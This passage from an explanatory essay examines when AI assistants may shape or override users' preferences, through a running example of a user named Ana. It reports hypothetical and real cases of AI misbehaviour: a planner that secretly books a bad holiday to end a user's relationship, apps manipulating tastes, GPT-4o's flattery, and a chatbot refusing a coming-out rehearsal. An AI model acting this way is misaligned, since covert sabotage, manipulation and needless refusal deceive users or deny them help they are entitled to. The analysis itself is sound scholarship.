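The same budget could rule out a very good teacher. Kanwal and Tran therefore allow the baseline to vary, so developers might compare an AI tutor with a human one. They also concede that comparing with no intervention isn't enough when someone is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. So anyone calculating how much the app changed Ana must first decide what it should have left unchanged.

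The formula also compares averages. If an app had an even chance of making Ana fonder of clips or fonder of books by the same amount, her expected preferences might not change, and the app would use none of its budget. Epistemic integrity wouldn't rule this out either, because a funny clip needn't cause false beliefs.

### Growth that a person works for

Scores alone may not separate growth from manipulation, as Carroll and colleagues show with two stories. In one, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but they would turn him into a believer who does. In the other, Diana is tired and doomscrolling, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more nudges, even at times when she will be too tired to want them.

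The two stories have the same mathematical structure and the same scores. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, but a rule based only on the scores would have to treat them alike. Developers could add more detail to the model, such as whether the AI lied, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could include everything that matters.

The model leaves out what Bob and Diana themselves contribute to the change. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) makes a person's own contribution central to her account of *aspiration*, in which someone works to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp. A review of *Aspiration*, the book this text comes from, gives the example of Gina, a student who doesn't care much for classical music but has glimpsed something in it and wonders whether to take a music appreciation course.

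Callard argues that Gina can't acquire the value by endorsing it. People endorse things on the basis of values they already have, and even if Gina concludes that she ought to love music, she still doesn't love it.

This raises a problem that Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Gina's love of music follows from her old values, she has only worked out the implications of who she already was. If it doesn't, it seems to be an accident or someone else's doing. Callard answers that the music lover Gina is trying to become only sets the standard for her efforts. Ordinary causes, such as the course and hours of listening, can explain how she changes.

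On Callard's view, the later self's approval carries this authority only when the earlier self was already working towards becoming that later self. Gina was trying to become a music lover before she was one. Ana the fan is also a later self, but she never tried to become a fan of clips, so this argument gives us no reason to trust her approval.

Callard thinks aspirants depend on teachers, mentors and friends, but that these people "assist, rather than substitute for" what the aspirant does. An AI could assist in the same way. If Ana wants to love difficult novels but is bored by page twenty, the AI might ask what she noticed, suggest a shorter book by the same author, or find her a reading group. An app that served only her present tastes would show her more clips instead.

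Aspiration also takes time. In a second review titled *Aspiration*, Thomason describes how Callard applies this to parenthood. People usually imagine having children, read about it and watch other families before they decide, so the decision is one moment in a longer change. That partly answers Paul's worry that people can't know what they are choosing. It also means that an AI could learn something about the values Ana hopes to acquire before she acquires them.

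But a change can be legitimate without aspiration. If Ana asked her app to stop her craving clips, and it did so without any effort from her, few people would call that manipulation. Huckleberry Finn came to see Jim as his equal without setting out to, and the change made him better. Nor does aspiration guarantee that a change is good, since a recruit to a cult may study hard and struggle with doubts for years. An assistant could also plant the aspiration by praising novels at well-chosen moments until Ana began to suspect that she was missing something.

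### Tests that researchers could run

Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and proposed that people should have to approve of it both before and after. Carroll and colleagues regard their own rule as a generalisation of his.

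A before-and-after test is easy to run. An assistant could ask Ana in January whether she would want it to make her care less about visiting her mother, store the answer where it can't alter it, and ask again in December. She would probably have said no in January, so the assistant that talked her out of visiting would fail. But the test also rules out some good changes. Before his weeks on the raft, Huck would have objected to becoming someone who helps a slave escape. Nobody designed those weeks to change his mind, though, and a company that designs an assistant for millions of people has less excuse for overriding their objections. The test works better as a limit on what an AI should set out to do than as a definition of growth.

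The *disclosure* test checks whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. Researchers could tell a random half of an app's users how it picks clips and what the expected effect is. If their tastes then change much less than other users' do, the influence depended partly on users not knowing about it. If disclosure makes no difference, the app may still be manipulative, because people can understand how a habit hooks them and still be unable to stop. Some harmless encouragement might also work less well once someone explains it.

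To test *reversibility*, researchers could switch the app off for a month, then ask Ana what she values and whether she wants it back. They would need a randomly chosen comparison group that kept the app, as in the trials of companion chatbots, because her views might have changed anyway. If her approval faded without the app, it probably depended on the app. If it lasted, researchers could conclude less, since habits can outlast their cause. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people's phone use stayed lower for weeks after the payments stopped. Good changes can also be hard to undo. For example, someone who has learned to love novels can't easily go back to finding them dull.

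Transcripts already contain some evidence of a person's own part in a change, because they show who first raised an idea, whether the user ever disagreed, and who wrote the words. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and gave instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and immediately returned for the next instruction. By Callard's standard, this is much closer to substitution than to assistance.

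A transcript doesn't show whether Ana had some sense of a value before the assistant mentioned it, unless she said so at the time. Asking for her reasons is also unreliable, since people defend choices they never made. A more informative test would be to give her a case she and the assistant had never discussed, such as what she would owe her brother if he fell ill, and let her work it out without help. If she can, she has at least made the value her own enough to use it, though she might never have held it without a year of suggestions.

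## When may an assistant put deeper values ahead of a request?

Even an assistant that never tried to change Ana would get requests that conflict with what she has said about herself. In January she tells it that she wants to be someone who reads at night. At midnight one night in March, she asks it for another hour of clips. The next evening, after a row with her brother about their mother, she asks it to write him a message saying she is finished with him. The assistant has some reason to think that a calmer Ana would disown both requests. It can carry them out anyway, or give some weight to what it thinks she values more deeply.

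### The inner Ana

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, the economist Robert Sugden criticises behavioural economists who want to correct people's choices to make them better off "as judged by themselves". In practice, their standard is what someone would choose with perfect information, attention, self-control and reasoning. Sugden argues that this assumes an *inner rational agent*, who has consistent preferences but acts through an error-prone psychological shell. He thinks no such agent exists. Nobody has explained how it reasons, and psychologists don't need it to explain what people do.

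Sugden also doubts the reply economists could make, that Ana's deeper concerns are stable even though her choices vary. Her sense of what matters may depend on the moment as much as her choice of video does, so that laughter seems important at midnight and books at breakfast. Sugden cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that whatever we are thinking about seems more important than it is. An interviewer who asks Ana about reading may therefore make reading seem more important to her than it is.

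Sugden's main example is an experiment by Bernheim and two colleagues. Suppose a participant called Norma says how much she values two investments today. The first is described as $100 that grows to $200 in ten years, and the second as $100 that earns 7.2% a year for ten years. Both pay the same. If Norma values them differently and doesn't understand compound interest, the researchers treat her answer to the first description as correct. Sugden objects that a final payout and a yearly return are like two languages for the same facts. Norma doesn't know the mathematics that economists use, but he thinks it is elitist to infer from this that her everyday decisions are mistaken.

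He accepts that correcting a plain mistake of fact may be harmless, as when Norma picks a box of fruit because she misremembers what is in it.

Sugden wants planners to care about people's opportunities instead. He compares this to advising a 30-year-old about a pension. A larger pension is better for her whether she spends it on a cruise, nursing care or a home for stray dogs, and the adviser doesn't have to judge which is worthwhile. Sugden is writing about markets and public policy, but the idea extends to assistants. Ana's assistant would show her what she could do with her evening and leave the choice to her.

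The objection is more serious when a company reconstructs the preferences. Whoever defines "reflective" decides which of Ana's wants count, and a company that sells audiobooks may sincerely conclude that deep down she wants audiobooks. If she protests, it can treat her protest as another impulse. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) calls AI companies' power to define truth and proper behaviour for the whole world "private, unaccountable sovereignty".

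Ana is an easier case than most, because she has said what she wants. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that "as judged by themselves" has two readings. One covers a wide range of policies but no longer rules out paternalism. The other covers far fewer cases, because it requires that people really want to make the choices the policy steers them towards. Ana's wish to read seems to meet this requirement. Her wish to stay on good terms with her brother may not, if the assistant has only guessed at it.

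### A person who disagrees with herself

Sugden gives a good reason not to invent preferences for Ana. But an assistant still has to interpret what she says, because even a request for a message that "ends this argument" can mean more than one thing.

Jan Kulveit's *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), written with a co-author, identifies a more basic difficulty. In its simple model, a person consists of several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process Σ that turns what the parts want into action. "What Ana wants" could then mean at least three things:

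- the output of Σ, which is what she asks for or does
- what the individual parts want
- the output of a better process than hers, in which no part could gain without another losing

An AI that fulfils a user's request can damage the user's other values. Kulveit imagines a user who asks for help to be more productive at work. The AI works out that friends, family, sport and art all take attention away from work, so it makes the user care less about them.

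An AI that serves parts of a person can override the person as a whole. In Kulveit's other example, a user asks for a nice place to go on holiday with her partner. The AI simulates years of her inner dialogue and concludes that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone. It books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight that will end the relationship. Even if the AI is right about the relationship, it shouldn't do this, because she hasn't decided to leave him.

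Asking which part of themselves a person endorses may not help. Kulveit thinks that including people's preferences about their own preferences only moves the conflict up a level, where it may have several stable solutions. Ana might become a steady reader or come to accept watching clips.

Kulveit and Sugden therefore agree that there may be no single consistent Ana to consult. But Sugden's standard runs into the same problem when Ana asks for a lock on the app. The lock gives her a new option at nine o'clock but takes one away at midnight, and someone has to decide whether this leaves her with more opportunity or less. An assistant that always obeys her latest request has decided in favour of what she wants at midnight over what she wanted at nine.

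This gives the assistant a reason to remember what she said in January, but it doesn't show that the January statement should take priority over her midnight request. The request could even be the better guide, as Huckleberry Finn's impulse was. If Ana's brother has bullied her for years and she has always talked herself into forgiving him, her angry message might be her first sensible response to him.

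### What two developers prescribe

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Its main writers were Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, the same Carlsmith who doubts that any one path of ideal reflection is the right one. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, list five things Claude should attend to when someone asks for help. For Ana's two requests, they might come to this:

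| What Claude attends to | Another hour of clips | A message to her brother |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | About an hour of things she finds funny | A few lines saying she is finished with him |
| Final goals | Winding down before sleep | No longer being the one who gives in |
| Unstated standards | Nothing that wakes her partner | The way she normally talks to him |
| Autonomy | It is her evening | She decides whom she talks to |
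| Wellbeing | She keeps complaining of tired mornings | She could lose a brother over one bad week |

Askell and Carlsmith give no formula for combining these. They want Claude to find the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask when the request is genuinely unclear. They also warn against assuming too much about what someone "really" wants. If a user wants code fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should then do it the user's way.

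Askell and Carlsmith give reflective values a clear role when users rely on Claude. Such reliance is acceptable if the user would approve of it on reflection. A person who wants a program written may be happy never to learn how to write one, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about their having other people to turn to. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by doing people good rather than making them feel compelled to return. Askell and Carlsmith regard flattery as corrosive and rule out even white lies, but they also call paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

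Under this guidance, Claude would probably find Ana her hour of clips. It wouldn't start a second hour she hadn't asked for. It would also write the message, but it wouldn't tell her she was right just to please her.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Within OpenAI's limits and under human oversight, models should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five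 Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part of the document covers how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone intends.

The passage closest to Ana's case is in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, where OpenAI warns against two opposite failures. A model that only takes instructions literally, or seeks immediate approval, is of little use in situations the user didn't foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to new information or a chance to think. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this and help them reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have already made.

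Ana's message is almost the same case. The assistant could mention that she may feel differently tomorrow, then write what she asked for if she still wants it. Before playing the clips, it could also remind her once that she had hoped to read.

Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as warning people when they are being foolish and then letting them be foolish. He complains that many of the new examples are too easy because several principles support the same answer, so neither a reader nor a model learns what to do when principles conflict. The angry email example seems open to this criticism, since for most angry emails waiting until morning does no harm. It doesn't show what an assistant should do when waiting could do harm, as when a woman has finally found the courage to break with a bully and may lose it overnight.

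Both companies use reflective values mainly to limit what the assistant does on its own initiative, such as encouraging dependence or prolonging a session. Neither treats a guess about those values as permission to overrule the user. This answers most of Sugden's objection, but the company still decides which regrets are worth mentioning, and few people would want an assistant to ask, for example, whether they might regret going to church.

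### What the models do

Neither document shows how the models actually behave. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' published standards and their models' conduct. Its example is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which OpenAI released when it already had a detailed specification.

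The guidance on reliance has the most relevant evidence. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat a chatbot as an all-knowing authority on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job or stay in a relationship. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who were often unaware that they used AI this way and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis.

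Such people apparently relied on AI in a way they didn't endorse on reflection, which is what Anthropic's test is meant to prevent. But 52 is a small sample, and someone who has just learned that a computer classified them as treating AI like an oracle may feel they ought to disapprove of doing so. The researchers attribute the reliance partly to how people see AI and partly to how the models behave, so better instructions to models could fix only some of it.

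### A floor under everyone's preferences

If developers don't trust either Ana's requests or a reconstruction of her values, they could hold the assistant to standards that don't depend on either. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a June 2026 paper by Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan, proposes a floor that no user's or society's preferences can lower. The assistant should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, and it must stay accurate, honest and within the law. Developers can adapt everything above this floor to the user, including tone, customs and most trade-offs between values.

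Kazeev and Phan make honesty a constraint instead of one more thing to weigh. An example shows why. Suppose Ana wants to make up with her brother, and a reconciliation is worth 100 units to her. Telling her, without any evidence, that he is probably sorry would raise the chance of a reconciliation from 40% to 60%, a gain of 20 units. If the developer sets the penalty for lying at 10 units, the assistant lies. A penalty of 30 would prevent this lie but not one that gained 40. With honesty as a constraint, the assistant compares only honest replies, however much a lie would gain.

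Kazeev and Phan call sycophancy and paternalism mirror images, since sycophancy deceives people to win their approval and paternalism deceives them for their own good. The constraint rules out both. It would also have stopped Kulveit's holiday planner, which could sabotage the trip only by hiding what it was doing.

The floor leaves out much that matters to Ana's brother. Kazeev and Phan want developers to judge relationship advice by results, such as whether the relationship recovers, but the user's goal determines which result counts. If Ana never wants to see him again, a competent assistant helps her achieve that. The assistant may not invent accusations against him, but the floor permits a cruel message if it is true.

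Lawfulness causes difficulties too. Kazeev and Phan treat it chiefly as a bar on acts such as bribery, fabricating evidence and escaping legitimate courts, and they regard unjust laws as a separate problem. Huckleberry Finn faced that problem because helping Jim was a crime. He also saved Jim by lying to two armed men. An assistant in Huck's place could have refused to answer them, since refusing satisfies every constraint, but it couldn't have lied.

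The floor also depends partly on reflective values. Kazeev and Phan defend it partly by arguing that when people think about the AI they would want to deal with, they aspire to one that is accurate and doesn't flatter. This makes the floor a reconstruction of people's considered preferences, but it is much safer than a profile of Ana because it is public and the same for everybody.

### By default, or on request

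People's instructions to AI give some support to the floor. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who each wrote a few sentences on how an AI should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truthfulness: some wanted expert consensus, while others wanted to hear every side or to get unpopular facts.

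People rejected influence more often than any other trait. About 18% didn't want AI to push a position on users, and fewer than 1% wanted it to. Many of the 18% wanted the AI to leave decisions to the human. This seems to support Sugden, but the share who object to advice about their own lives is probably smaller than 18%, because the category also includes complaints about political bias.

Of the 11% of people who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour, 23% were against and the rest had mixed feelings. One critic wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent and was frustrated when the chatbot refused to play the parent.

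Many people also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if someone asks. One wrote that it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A rater who picks the better of two replies can't express such a rule, because the choice shows which reply suits this conversation but not whether the user may ask for the other. Some people added things an AI should never do, though they disagreed about them. One wanted it never to refuse a topic, and another wanted it never to recommend anything unfair or illegal.

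These were quick answers, averaging about 40 words, from English-speaking online workers. The question invited people to describe how the AI should adapt to different contexts, which must have encouraged some of the distinctions. Two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately. The percentages are therefore rough, but the distinction between defaults and requests is useful because it lets Ana's stated values shape what the assistant normally does while leaving her free to ask for something else.

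### From a question to a refusal

Asking is the least intrusive thing an assistant can do. A question gives the assistant information it lacks and leaves the decision with Ana. But questions are annoying, and Askell and Carlsmith consider it overcautious for an assistant to ask more than necessary. A question can also be loaded, such as "Are you sure you want to hurt him?"

A rough rule is to ask when

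chance that the answer changes what the assistant does × loss avoided > annoyance

Suppose the annoyance of being asked counts as 1 unit of harm. If there is a 20% chance that Ana would withdraw the message, and sending it by mistake would harm her by 30, asking has an expected benefit of 6, which outweighs the annoyance. At midnight there may be only a 10% chance that she gives up her clips if asked, which would benefit her by 2 that night. The expected benefit of asking is then 0.2, less than the annoyance, so the assistant should just play them. But it could ask at breakfast how she wants her evenings to go. If there is a 60% chance that she chooses a limit, and the limit benefits her by 2 on each of 22 nights, that question has an expected benefit of about 26.

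Her answer becomes a default she has set herself, so nobody has to reconstruct her preferences. She could have the assistant offer a chapter of her novel before any clips, and hold messages to her brother until morning if she writes them after ten. The Model Spec allows this, since users can override many of its principles explicitly and its weakest defaults with only a hint.

It is hard to decide when Ana may lift her own rule. If one word at midnight is enough, the rule does little more than remind her, but if she can never lift it, she is bound in March by what she chose in January, even if she has changed her mind for good reasons or is ill in bed and needs a laugh. It is probably best to let her choose in advance how hard the rule should be to lift, as people did in the experiment with time limits. A default also covers only what she foresaw, and she may never have imagined wanting to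 cut off her brother.

When she hasn't set a rule, the assistant can disagree with her openly. It might say that the message will be hard to take back and that it has heard only her side. This treats her as an adult who can weigh a reason. But it also influences her, which many people say they don't want, and the experiments on sycophancy suggest that a critical reply can considerably change how people treat each other. An assistant that has never heard from her brother should use that influence modestly. It should give its reason once and then write the message, because repeating itself until she gives in would amount to refusing.

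An assistant needs a different kind of reason to refuse a request. Ana's deeper values don't justify refusing her the clips, which harm nobody else, unless she has asked for a lock. They also don't justify refusing to write the message, since she is entitled to stop speaking to her brother even if she comes to regret it. The assistant should refuse when a request would wrong someone else, as Huck's would have wronged Jim, or would violate a minimum standard that applies to every user. The objection to refusing is that developers define these grounds too broadly, which harmed the person who wanted to rehearse coming out.

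Suppose Ana wants the message to her brother to say, falsely, that their mother cried all night because of him. The assistant should leave that line out, tell Ana it has done so, and write the rest. Askell and Carlsmith call this acting as a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude needn't always explain why it won't do something, but it shouldn't quietly do a worse job and present it as its best. If the assistant secretly softened the message instead, Ana would be sending words she hadn't chosen, and her brother would reply as if they were hers.
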